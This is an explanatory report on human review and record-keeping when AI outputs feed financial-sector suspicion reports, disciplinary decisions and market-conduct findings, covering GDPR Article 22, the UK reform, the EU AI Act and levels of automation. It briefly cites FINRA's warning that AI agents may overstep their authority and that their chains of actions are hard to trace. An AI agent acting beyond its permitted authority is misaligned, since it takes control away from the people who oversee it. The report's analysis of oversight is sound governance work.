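# Human Review and Evidence Retention for AI Outputs in Regulatory and Disciplinary Decisions

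## Which decisions are at issue, and where does AI enter them?

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before an organisation acts on it. An AI output is anything the system produces that a decision may rest on, such as a score, warning, summary, draft or recommendation. Evidence retention means that the organisation keeps the inputs, outputs, software versions, human actions and reasons behind a decision for a set period, so that someone can check the decision later. Financial services is the most developed case, mainly because banks and brokerages had to supervise their staff and keep records for a regulator long before they had AI.

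Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *About AI In Financial Services* (2026) lists monitoring employees and reporting data to regulators among the uses of AI in the sector. Regulators also use AI to oversee the firms. The rules in the EU, the UK and the US mostly allow these uses on the condition that a person stays in charge of the outcome. How effective that condition is depends on when in the process the person reviews the case and how much is still undecided at that point.

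### Three kinds of decision

Regulatory reporting means sending an authority the information that a firm owes it. Most of this is bulk data. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in UK finance, receives over 8 billion transaction reports a year under one set of rules alone, according to *Composing the future* (Holland, 2025), a speech by its director of market oversight. Nobody at a firm decides on each of those separately. For a suspicion report, by contrast, someone at the firm has to decide that a customer's money or a trade looks like crime or market abuse, and tell the authorities. A firm that reports too little, or wrongly, risks a fine. The person named in the report normally isn't told, because the law forbids the firm to tip them off, and may first notice when the bank freezes an account or an investigator calls.

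Employers handle staff discipline. Compliance or human resources investigates, a manager or a panel decides, and the employee can lose a bonus or the job. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* describes the position in US finance, where brokerages answer to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. A firm that finds misconduct must establish its cause, its extent and any harm to customers. It also has reporting duties under FINRA's Rule 4530 and through Forms U4 and U5, which firms use to register brokers and report their departures, so a dismissal can also hurt a broker's prospects with the next employer. Typical offences, such as unauthorised trading, undisclosed outside accounts or unapproved messages to the public, leave traces in data that automated surveillance can search for.

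Market-conduct assessment means judging whether trading, selling or the treatment of customers breaks the rules. Firms assess their own conduct and regulators assess the firms, often over the same events. The penalties can be the heaviest of any decision covered here. The FCA's *Renaissance at market speed* lists convictions, fines, bans and prison sentences among recent results. Firms can also be penalised for weak checks when nobody intended harm. The paper mentions that the FCA fined a Citigroup entity £27.7 million because weak systems and controls let a trader sell $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake.

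### From signal to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a trader at a London investment bank writes to a friend at a hedge fund on a work chat on Thursday afternoon, "I wouldn't be holding that over the weekend." On Friday evening, a listed company that the bank advises issues a profit warning, and on Monday its shares fall by a fifth. The bank's surveillance system gives the message a high score for insider dealing, and a language model adds a three-line summary. The bank may report its suspicion to the FCA, call the trader to a disciplinary hearing, or both. The FCA may later examine how the bank handled the message and form a view of the bank itself. The trader may have passed on inside information, or "that" may have been a position in crude oil, which much of the market was selling that week.

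Whichever of the three decisions is at stake, the case runs through much the same steps.

| Step | In the trader's case | What AI can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The trader sends the message; the shares later fall | Transcribe calls, match chats with trades |
| Alert | The surveillance system marks the message for attention | Apply a rule, compute a score, discard alerts that look irrelevant |
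| Investigation | An analyst reads the surrounding messages, checks the friend's dealings as far as possible and hears the trader | Search and summarise the material; fetch more of it |
| Finding | The investigator concludes that the trader did or did not break a rule | Propose a conclusion and draft the reasoning |
| Decision | The bank reports, dismisses or clears the trader; the FCA acts or lets the matter rest | Recommend an outcome, draft the filing or the letter, submit it |
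| Record | The bank keeps the message, the score, the notes and the reasons | Log outputs and versions, write up the case notes |
| Appeal | The trader or the bank contests the outcome | Put the file in order, draft a reply |

An alert flags an event that may need investigation, while a finding is a conclusion, reached after investigation, that somebody did or did not break a rule. Much of what can go wrong in this field comes from treating an alert as a finding. Real cases are also less orderly than the table suggests. A firm can send a suspicion report well before anybody has made a finding, because the report requires only a suspicion. The record is of little use if the firm starts it only at the sixth step.

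The technologies that do this work fail in different ways. The oldest is the fixed rule, which raises an alert whenever a message contains a word from a list, or whenever an employee trades within a set number of days of a company announcement. Anybody can read the rule and see why it raised an alert. But it flags many harmless messages, and a word list would probably miss the trader's remark, which contains no suspicious word.

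A machine-learning model works from past examples instead. It scores each message by how closely it resembles known cases, and the firm sets the score above which an alert goes to a person. Bloomberg (2026) sells such models to detect insider dealing and monitor personal trading, and applies a large language model to their results to improve relevance and reduce false alarms. Other products combine data that used to be separate. *AI surveillance tool brings prediction markets under compliance watch* (Cohen, 2026) describes a MyComplianceOffice product that links employees' Slack and Telegram chats with trades on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Outside finance, the UK's competition authority scans public tender data for patterns that may point to a cartel.

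Language models also produce text. According to FINRA's *GenAI*, US brokerages most commonly use generative AI to summarize long texts and extract facts from them, which is also much of what an investigator does at the start of a case. FINRA warns that models can hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact, and can misread rules and policies. Such an error is worse than a wrong score in one respect, because an analyst may read the summary instead of the original message, whereas a score directs the analyst to that message.

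An agent goes further, because it can act. FINRA describes agents as systems that plan, decide and act towards a goal without predefined rules. The risks it lists include agents that overstep their authority and chains of steps that are hard to trace afterwards. In the trader's case, an agent could pull the chat logs, close the alert or submit the report, and so carry out several rows of the table with no person involved in between. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA is building a "market first responder" agent to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale-market transactions, which would free human supervisors for more complex work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) notes that the FCA also intends to use AI to analyse firms' returns and spot missing or worrying information. The report that ends a firm's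 process is the regulator's first signal, so there may soon be cases where one machine prepares a report and another is the first to process it.

### When an output settles the matter

An AI output informs a decision when the person deciding has other material to consider, understands the output well enough to doubt it, and sometimes decides against it. The output settles the decision when the result would have been the same whoever signed it. The difference matters legally because data-protection law in the EU and the UK has special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which no human had a meaningful part. However, the difference does not show on paper, because the decision letter carries a human name in both cases.

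*Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud* (Chakraborty and Bhatia) describes a recent example from India's market regulator, Sebi. Sebi began enforcement action against a unit of JPMorgan six days after its surveillance systems flagged suspicious activity in a new closing auction. An alert from AI and machine-learning tools was among the factors behind the case. Sebi imposed a trading ban, lifted it after impounding the alleged gains, and is still investigating. It requires officials to review and adjust the output of its AI systems so that decisions comply with the rules and stand up in court. By this account, the alert informed the decision. But Sebi imposed the ban long before any final finding, and outsiders cannot tell how much other evidence the officials had in those six days, or whether any of them argued against the action.

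The clearest cases of an AI output settling a matter are those that no person sees. Suppose the language model behind the bank's surveillance system had classed the trader's message as small talk and removed the alert. No analyst would have opened the case, and the output alone would have determined that the bank did not investigate or report, although the bank's procedures might promise human review of every alert. Vendors have a good argument for such filters. A customer quoted by Bloomberg says that fewer false positives let the compliance team concentrate on meaningful review, and a team with too many false alarms does not review anything properly. But the firm will not see the filter's mistakes unless it regularly checks a sample of the alerts the filter removed.

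Summaries have a similar effect at a later step. Whether "that" meant the company's shares or crude oil depends on what the two friends had written earlier in the week. If the summary states that the trader advised selling the shares, the model has resolved the one question that mattered, and an analyst with forty alerts to clear before the evening may never learn that the message was ambiguous.

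Holland gives competence as one reason to require a person. In November 2025 he claimed that skilled analysts understand context and intent, and may recognise conduct as deceptive where a machine does not. Claims of this kind weaken as models improve. A second reason is accountability. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report Holland's remark that the rules were written with individuals in mind, and that regulators are experienced in questioning, directing and taking action against individuals. This reason would hold even if the machine were always right. Four UK regulators similarly hold, in a joint statement on personal AI agents, that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the duties of the organisation that deploys it. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the statement.

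The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that firms' representatives, meeting in late 2025, said agents call the idea of a "human in the loop" into question. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Hong Kong's securities regulator has moved some way towards this position. It wants controls proportionate to a system's permissions and potential impact, and does not require human approval of every output or action, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*. In practice, both views lead to levels of automation, which define how much of a task a system may carry out before a person must act.

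### How much firms automate

For two years, the standard figures came from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024. Firms reported that more than half of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. About 24% were semi-autonomous, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions, and 2% were fully autonomous.

The successor survey appeared on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, and 105 answered the full questionnaire, which had detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down agent use at those 105. Agents provide decision support at 80% of them, carry out actions within predefined rules at 46%, and have conditional autonomy at 22%, meaning that certain actions need a person's approval. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy, which start and complete actions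 with little human involvement at the time. The categories overlap because one firm may run several agents.

The old and new 2% figures don't show that nothing has changed, because the older is a share of AI uses and the newer is a share of firms, or two firms out of 105. The respondents also changed between the surveys, and Legal 500 point out that the results describe the participants, not the sector. Counting by firm also understates the importance of the ten respondents that account for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that matter most to the business, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

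Still, the firms do seem cautious about high-stakes actions. No more than 9% use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or expect to within a year. But while about 94% have a firm-wide AI policy, standard or set of principles, only around half report ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

Other surveys report much higher figures. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Much of the gap probably comes from different meanings of "autonomy". An agent that acts within preset rules has some autonomy, but the UK survey puts it in a category well short of broad autonomy.

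Figures on the three decisions themselves are scarcer. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports on a study, published in November 2026, in which 86% of Hong Kong financial institutions used generative AI for regulatory compliance or planned to, chiefly to combat financial crime and monitor compliance. The nearest figure on filings comes from the consultancy EY (2026), which surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders across all sectors. Among organisations that can monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect their errors and recover from them, 46% would trust an agent to act on a regulatory filing without prior human approval, compared with 24% of the rest. The first group makes up only 6% of the sample, roughly a hundred organisations. The question was also about trust, so the number that already let an agent file on its own may be much smaller.

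## When must a person take the decision, and what counts as a real review?

Most firms in those surveys involve a person at some stage of the process. In the EU and the UK, data-protection law determines whether they must, and whether a cursory review and sign-off is enough. The EU's AI Act will add separate duties at the end of 2027.

Both laws protect individuals, so they cover the three kinds of decision unevenly. A firm that disciplines an employee is plainly making a decision about a person, but a bank that sends the FCA its daily file of transaction reports is not. If the FCA concludes that the bank's controls were weak, that decision is about a company. Companies have no rights under data-protection law, although the traders and managers named in the file do. Suspicion reports are harder to classify because they name a person, but the harm usually comes from what happens after the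 report is made.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision must meet both conditions, so Article 22 doesn't apply if a human had a real part in the decision, however serious the result, or if a fully automated decision has little effect on anyone.

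Dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract, and the loss of a bonus would almost certainly be significant enough. An alert that puts the trader's message into an analyst's queue probably has neither kind of effect, because the trader may never hear of it. Suspension during an investigation is less clear, because the trader keeps their job and salary but can't trade, and the whole desk will notice.

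In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, even though it is worded as a "right". An employer can therefore break it even if the employee never objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

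An employer would struggle to fit a dismissal into any of these. Banks have always been able to dismiss traders without automated decisions, so they would find it hard to argue that automation is necessary for the employment contract. Consent is doubtful too, since few employees feel free to refuse what their employer proposes. National law could authorise some automated decisions, and the GDPR's preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. But without such a law, an EU employer needs a person to take the decision.

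### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase the parts she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

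That argument would have put the score outside Article 22, but the CJEU found that each of the article's conditions was met. The concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it was profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability, behaviour or performance at work. The German court that referred the case had found that the score also had the necessary effect, since a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. Calculating the score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it.

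The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If SCHUFA were right, it would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The Court did not examine what loan officers did with individual applications, or say at what rate of agreement a lender starts to draw "strongly" on a score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part in the decision but followed the score nearly every time. That reading is plausible, but the Court didn't discuss what those staff would have had to do for their involvement to count.

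Suppose a vendor gives each trader a monthly misconduct score, based on chats, trades and expense claims, and the bank's managers withhold the bonus of almost everyone who scores above 80. The score is profiling, and the lost bonus is significant. On the Court's reasoning, the vendor would be making an automated decision each time it calculated a score, and would need one of the three exceptions. If the bank runs the software itself, there is no third party, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise in the same form. But the bank would be directly in breach, because its managers only pass on the software's result.

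The alert about the trader's message is different. If analysts close most alerts, a high score usually does not lead to punishment, so it would be hard to call the score a decision. It could become one at the disciplinary stage if the panel treats the score as proof and stops looking at the messages.

If a system is very accurate, a careful reviewer will agree with it nearly every time, so a high rate of agreement is not conclusive either. A firm with such a system needs other evidence that its managers are deciding, such as notes of what they checked besides the score and what they did in the few cases where those checks conflicted with the score.

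### The UK now permits what the EU prohibits

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026) records that they took effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

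Article 22A contains the definitions. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22C lists the safeguards for decisions that meet both definitions. The firm must

- give the person information about the decision,
- let them make representations about it,
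- let them obtain human intervention, and
- let them contest it.

Article 22D allows ministers to add to these safeguards and to specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

Data-protection law no longer requires a person to decide first, so a London bank may let software withhold a bonus if the bank has a lawful basis for using the data and puts the four safeguards in place. Employment law may still require a fair procedure.

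Article 22B is stricter about special category data, such as information on health, religion, ethnic origin or trade union membership. If a solely automated decision rests even partly on such data, the firm needs the person's explicit consent, unless the decision is necessary for a contract or the law requires or authorises it. In either of those cases, the firm must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. This matters for surveillance because people discuss personal matters on work chats. If the trader had mentioned a hospital appointment in the same conversation, and the model had treated the absence that followed as suspicious, the bank could have come under the stricter rule without noticing.

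UK firms also cannot base a solely automated significant decision on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes for which they may use personal data without weighing them against the person's interests. Preventing and detecting crime is on the list, so a bank might well choose this basis for the surveillance itself.

The ICO published its interpretation of these rules in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. One chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that a decision in automated decision-making (ADM) must involve some evaluation of personal information. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision in advance, and the till only applies it. This reasoning makes less sense for discipline than for payment cards. A bank could set a rule that an employee loses a tenth of their bonus after three late disclosures of personal trades, and let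 software apply it. The bank would argue that a human decided when writing the rule, although nobody would have looked at why the third disclosure was late. A related point in the draft weighs against that argument, because the ICO does not accept that designing a system counts as meaningful involvement in the system's later decisions.

The ICO tells firms to judge whether a decision is significant by considering, among other things, its effects on a person's finances, employment and reputation. It gives freezing a bank account for suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. A bank that freezes an account automatically must explain the decision to the customer but must not tip the customer off about a suspicion report, and these duties can conflict unless an exemption applies. If a person decides on the freeze, Article 22C does not apply, but the bank still must not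 tip off the customer.

The draft also distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement takes place before the decision and, if it is meaningful, means that the decision was never solely automated. Human intervention takes place afterwards, when the affected person asks for it. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the firm must respond to such a request within a month, but may take two more months if the case is complex. For the trader, involvement means that somebody reads the messages before the dismissal letter goes out, whereas intervention may come several weeks after the trader has lost the job and the market has heard about it.

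This guidance is still in draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had indicated that it would publish the final version in the summer, but a late-November item in the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still lists guidance on automated decision-making as forthcoming. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, whereas the draft guidance shows only how the ICO interprets the law.

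### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act takes a product-safety approach. It lists certain uses of AI as high-risk and imposes duties on providers, who develop the systems, and on deployers, who use them under their own authority.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority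 and support.

Neither article requires a person to approve each output, except that two people must normally confirm a match made by remote biometric identification. A bank in Frankfurt could give its overseers everything Article 14 requires and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if it let the system dismiss a trader while they watched the dashboard.

Employment is one of the high-risk areas. The list covers recruitment and selection, decisions on the terms of work, promotion and termination, the allocation of tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these entries broadly. Behaviour may include adherence to workplace rules, and one example given is employee risk profiling, which closely resembles the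 misconduct score. A system also counts as making decisions if a human formally decides but relies significantly on its output.

The Commission makes an exception for surveillance systems that an employer uses exclusively to meet outside legal obligations. Such a system does not count as monitoring behaviour for employment purposes, provided that the employer doesn't also use it for those purposes. The draft's example is the logging of transactions to comply with market-abuse rules. The bank's chat surveillance would seem to qualify when the bank installs it. But if the system finds that a trader has passed on inside information, the bank can hardly keep the result from human resources. The trader's lawyer would then argue that the exception ends as soon as the employer also uses the system for discipline, and the Commission's wording supports that reading. The bank could argue that occasionally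 using an alert in a hearing doesn't change the system's purpose.

Market surveillance and financial-crime detection have no entry of their own on the high-risk list. The credit-scoring entry expressly excludes fraud detection. It also doesn't cover anti-money-laundering systems, unless the firm also uses them to assess people's creditworthiness.

How the rules apply to a public authority depends on what it is doing. A separate entry covers law enforcement, including AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence or profiles people in criminal investigations. Financial intelligence units, the national bodies that receive suspicion reports, fall outside that entry when they analyse information as an administrative task. A market regulator with both administrative and criminal powers would have to assess each use of AI separately, because insider dealing can lead to either kind of case. Courts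 consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the national label, so a very heavy fine might count as criminal even where national law calls it administrative.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for employment and the other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the core requirements stayed the same. However, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service before the new date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that buys surveillance software in 2027 may therefore avoid for years the duties that a firm buying it in 2028 must meet from the first day, although frequent model updates could bring its system under the rules sooner. The Act may also cover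 the London bank, because it applies to some deployers outside the EU if they use a system's output inside the EU. The guidelines are still a draft, on which the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026.

### What a reviewer must have, and do

The ICO gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data on which the decision rests. The ICO also wants a record of how the person was involved.

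New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation has written guidance for regulators that also covers decisions about companies. The ministry wants authorised people to take any decision that affects rights, obligations or public trust, and considers human judgement most important in licensing, enforcement, compliance assessments and decisions open to appeal. AI may sort applications by risk, check them for missing information or flag inconsistencies. The ministry's test of competence is stricter than the ICO's because a reviewer must be able to explain and defend the decision independently of the AI's suggestion.

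Put together, these sources give six conditions that an auditor or a court could check.

| Condition | What to check | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the reviewer can change the outcome | Rejecting the machine's suggestion needs a manager's approval; accepting it does not |
| Competence | Whether the reviewer knows what the score responds to and where it fails | The reviewer can defend the decision only by pointing to the score |
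| Time | Whether the caseload leaves room to read the evidence | The typical review takes less time than reading the messages would |
| Access to evidence | Whether the reviewer can open the original material and see the person's own account | The screen shows a score and a summary, with no link to the chat |
| Timing | Whether the review ends before the decision takes effect | The system has already suspended the employee |
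| Recorded reasons | Whether the notes state what the reviewer checked and why it was convincing | Hundreds of files contain the same sentence |

The ICO's list does not include time, but the other conditions depend on it. An analyst with full authority and excellent training can do little with a case in forty seconds. Neither regulator sets a minimum review time, and a sensible minimum would vary greatly between cases. Confirming that an employee forgot to fill in a form takes a moment, while establishing what two friends meant by "that" may take days.

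The ICO expects the reviewer to apply its criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions remain solely automated. A firm with more cases than its staff can read has to hire people, raise fewer cases, or accept that its decisions are solely automated and follow the rules for those. Sampling is still useful for finding errors in a filter, such as alerts that the bank's software wrongly discards. These errors harm the market rather than the trader, so data-protection law gives nobody a right to a human review of them, and the duty to catch them has to come from financial regulation.

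Suppose an analyst opens the trader's case on the Tuesday after the shares fell, as one of forty cases that day. The screen shows a high score and a summary in which the trader advises a friend to sell before the profit warning. The analyst remembers the fall in the share price, finds the story convincing and clicks "confirm". Closing the alert instead would have required a written justification. The system blocked the trader's access that morning, and the note in the file reads "consistent with alert". The decision has a person's name on it and the analyst did look at the case, but the review fails on almost every line of the table.

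In a sufficient review, the analyst opens the chat itself and reads what the two friends wrote during the week. If they had been arguing about crude oil since Tuesday, the remark looks very different. The analyst checks whether the trader was on the list of people who knew about the profit warning and, as far as the bank can see, whether the friend's fund sold the shares. Somebody hears the trader's explanation before any disciplinary decision. The note then sets out both readings of the message, the evidence for each, and why one seems more likely. All of this happens before the bank removes the trader's access or sends a letter.

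The careful analyst may well accept the AI's output. The same review may also justify one decision but not another. If the trader was on the list and the friend's fund sold on Friday afternoon, the bank probably has enough for a suspicion report to the FCA, even if it cannot yet prove that the trader passed anything on and so has no basis for a dismissal.

The ICO gives a much simpler example of meaningful involvement, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. This is convincing for lateness, where the record shows most of what matters, but it is a poor model for conduct cases. A manager who checked that the trader sent the message and that the shares fell on Monday would have reviewed the data in the same sense, but learned nothing about whether the trader was guilty.

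### Does the word "solely" invite token reviewers?

Critics say the test creates a perverse incentive. In the EU, a firm needs an exception and safeguards to let a machine decide alone, but it needs neither if it adds a person, so the cheapest response is to employ somebody to click "confirm". Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern for similar reasons.

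There is some evidence that labels matter. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's impact, cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. It adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead. The ICO concludes that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement, but this doesn't follow, because that involvement may be far from meaningful. In recruitment, the ICO itself believes that many employers who automate are probably relying on solely automated decisions. The assessment also uses the term inconsistently. It defines automated decision-making as having no meaningful human involvement, but applies the term to more than half of the AI uses in the 2024 finance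 survey, very few of which were fully autonomous.

Firms' own accounts of their checking are little help in judging whether a review is real. In another survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. A firm would count the analyst's click on "confirm" as a check, and perhaps as significant checking.

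A token reviewer gives a firm no legal advantage. The ICO was already treating rubber-stamped decisions as solely automated in 2019, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* shows, and the UK has now written "meaningful" into the statute. The SCHUFA ruling likewise depends on what lenders do with a score, whatever they call it. In a November 2026 report on online advertising, the ICO repeated that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*. A firm that relies on a token reviewer may be worse off than one that automates openly, because it will have set up none of the safeguards.

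The reply states the law correctly, but a breach is hard to detect. Because the firm has classified the decision as human, the employee receives a letter with a manager's name on it and no notice that the decision was automated, and so has little reason to complain about automation. A regulator could find out from review times, override rates and the notes in the files, but only if the firm has kept these records and somebody asks for them.

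The UK's reform may reduce the temptation to use a token reviewer, because a firm can now lawfully automate a decision without pretending that a person took it. But the firm must still inform everyone affected and provide human intervention on request, and using a token reviewer lets it avoid both duties until it is caught.

Having such a reviewer helps a firm less under the AI Act. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk. Human involvement can help show that a system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which may exempt it, but a system that profiles people, as a misconduct score does, never qualifies for this exemption. A firm also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts or a chain of agents, because the Commission assesses them together if they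 serve a high-risk purpose. In one of its examples, background-check software sorts job applicants by risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but in practice the output heavily influences who advances, and the Commission classifies the software as high-risk.

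## How are levels of permitted automation defined and enforced?

Data-protection law and the AI Act leave many steps of the trader's case unregulated. For example, Article 22 does not regulate who may search the chat logs, write the summary or close an alert without action. Firms set levels of automation for these steps.

### From ten levels to four

In 1978 MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person is told afterwards.

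A single scale suits a single action better than a process with many steps, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank's surveillance could have a very high level of automation for gathering information, since software collects every chat, but a low level for choosing an action, since a panel decides whether to dismiss. They judged each level mainly by its effect on the people involved, including their workload, grasp of the situation and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

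The four functions are hard to keep apart. A summary counts as analysis, but it can already settle what the trader's message meant. A bank therefore can't assume that heavily automating the early functions is harmless just because a person handles the last one.

Financial regulators now mostly use a shorter scale. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, published a supervisory toolkit for AI in May 2026. Mondaq summarises the toolkit's four levels of human involvement, which differ mainly in what happens when the person does nothing.

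| Level | What the system may do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | Recommend, but never act on a recommendation | Nothing happens |
| Human-in-the-loop | Act once a person approves | Nothing happens |
| Human-on-the-loop | Act unless a person objects | The system acts |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Act without human involvement | The system acts, because it was not waiting for anyone |

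Suppose the bank's system recommends suspending the trader's access at seven in the evening, after the analyst has gone home. With a human in control or in the loop, the trader still has access the next morning. With a human on the loop, the suspension takes effect because the analyst didn't object. Neither result is always safer, since waiting could spare an innocent trader a wrongful suspension but could also give a guilty one the night to delete messages.

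Human-in-control and human-in-the-loop have the same default but require different amounts of effort. With human-in-control, the analyst has to carry out the suspension, perhaps by writing to the IT department and giving a reason, while human-in-the-loop requires only one click. The extra work is a nuisance on a busy day, but it gives the analyst a moment to reconsider.

The levels also don't correspond exactly to the categories in data-protection law. If a system dismisses someone and nobody objects because nobody reviewed the case, the decision is solely automated, whatever level the firm assigns it. Human-on-the-loop is therefore rarely an option for dismissals in the EU. IOSCO is less demanding. Kris Nathanail, its director for standards development, said in IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), a podcast for UK investment managers, that supervisors would always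 expect a human somewhere in the chain. A manager who chose the settings a year ago would be in that chain, but the ICO would not count that as involvement in a particular decision.

The toolkit also does not require anyone to use a particular level. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive, with questions that supervisors may ask firms. But IOSCO's members oversee 99% of the world's capital markets, according to Nathanail, so firms can expect to be asked those questions.

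The UK has a second vocabulary from the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned and published in July 2026. It names five levels after the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver signs off key steps while the AI acts, which is close to human-in-the-loop. The observer is harder to classify because, in the example given in Mondaq's *The Mills Review*, the AI executes approved actions and logs them for human review, so the person may learn of a mistake only after the money has moved. A bank that reports "human oversight" at this level should say whether the person can still stop the AI's actions.

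### Which level for which task?

IOSCO's four levels describe how a person is involved, but they don't determine which tasks are allowed at each level. A supervisor using the toolkit judges how risky a system is from its human oversight, its complexity and the harm an error could do to clients, the market or the firm. Nathanail compares the result to a risk matrix that informs how much oversight a use of AI needs.

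Canada's federal government instead starts with the potential harm and sets the human role accordingly. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. A department fills in a questionnaire about the system, and the score determines its impact level. Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, where any effects are brief and reversible. Level II covers moderate impacts that the department can probably reverse. Level III impacts are high and difficult to reverse, and Level IV impacts are very high and irreversible. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

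This is stricter than IOSCO's approach because the department can't choose the human role itself, though it can influence the score. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards deducts 15% from its raw impact score, and the border between Levels II and III is 50%. A system with a raw score of 55% can therefore drop to Level II and lose its human decision-maker because the department consulted the right people and tested its data. Those safeguards may well reduce the number of errors, but they don't make a wrongful refusal easier to reverse.

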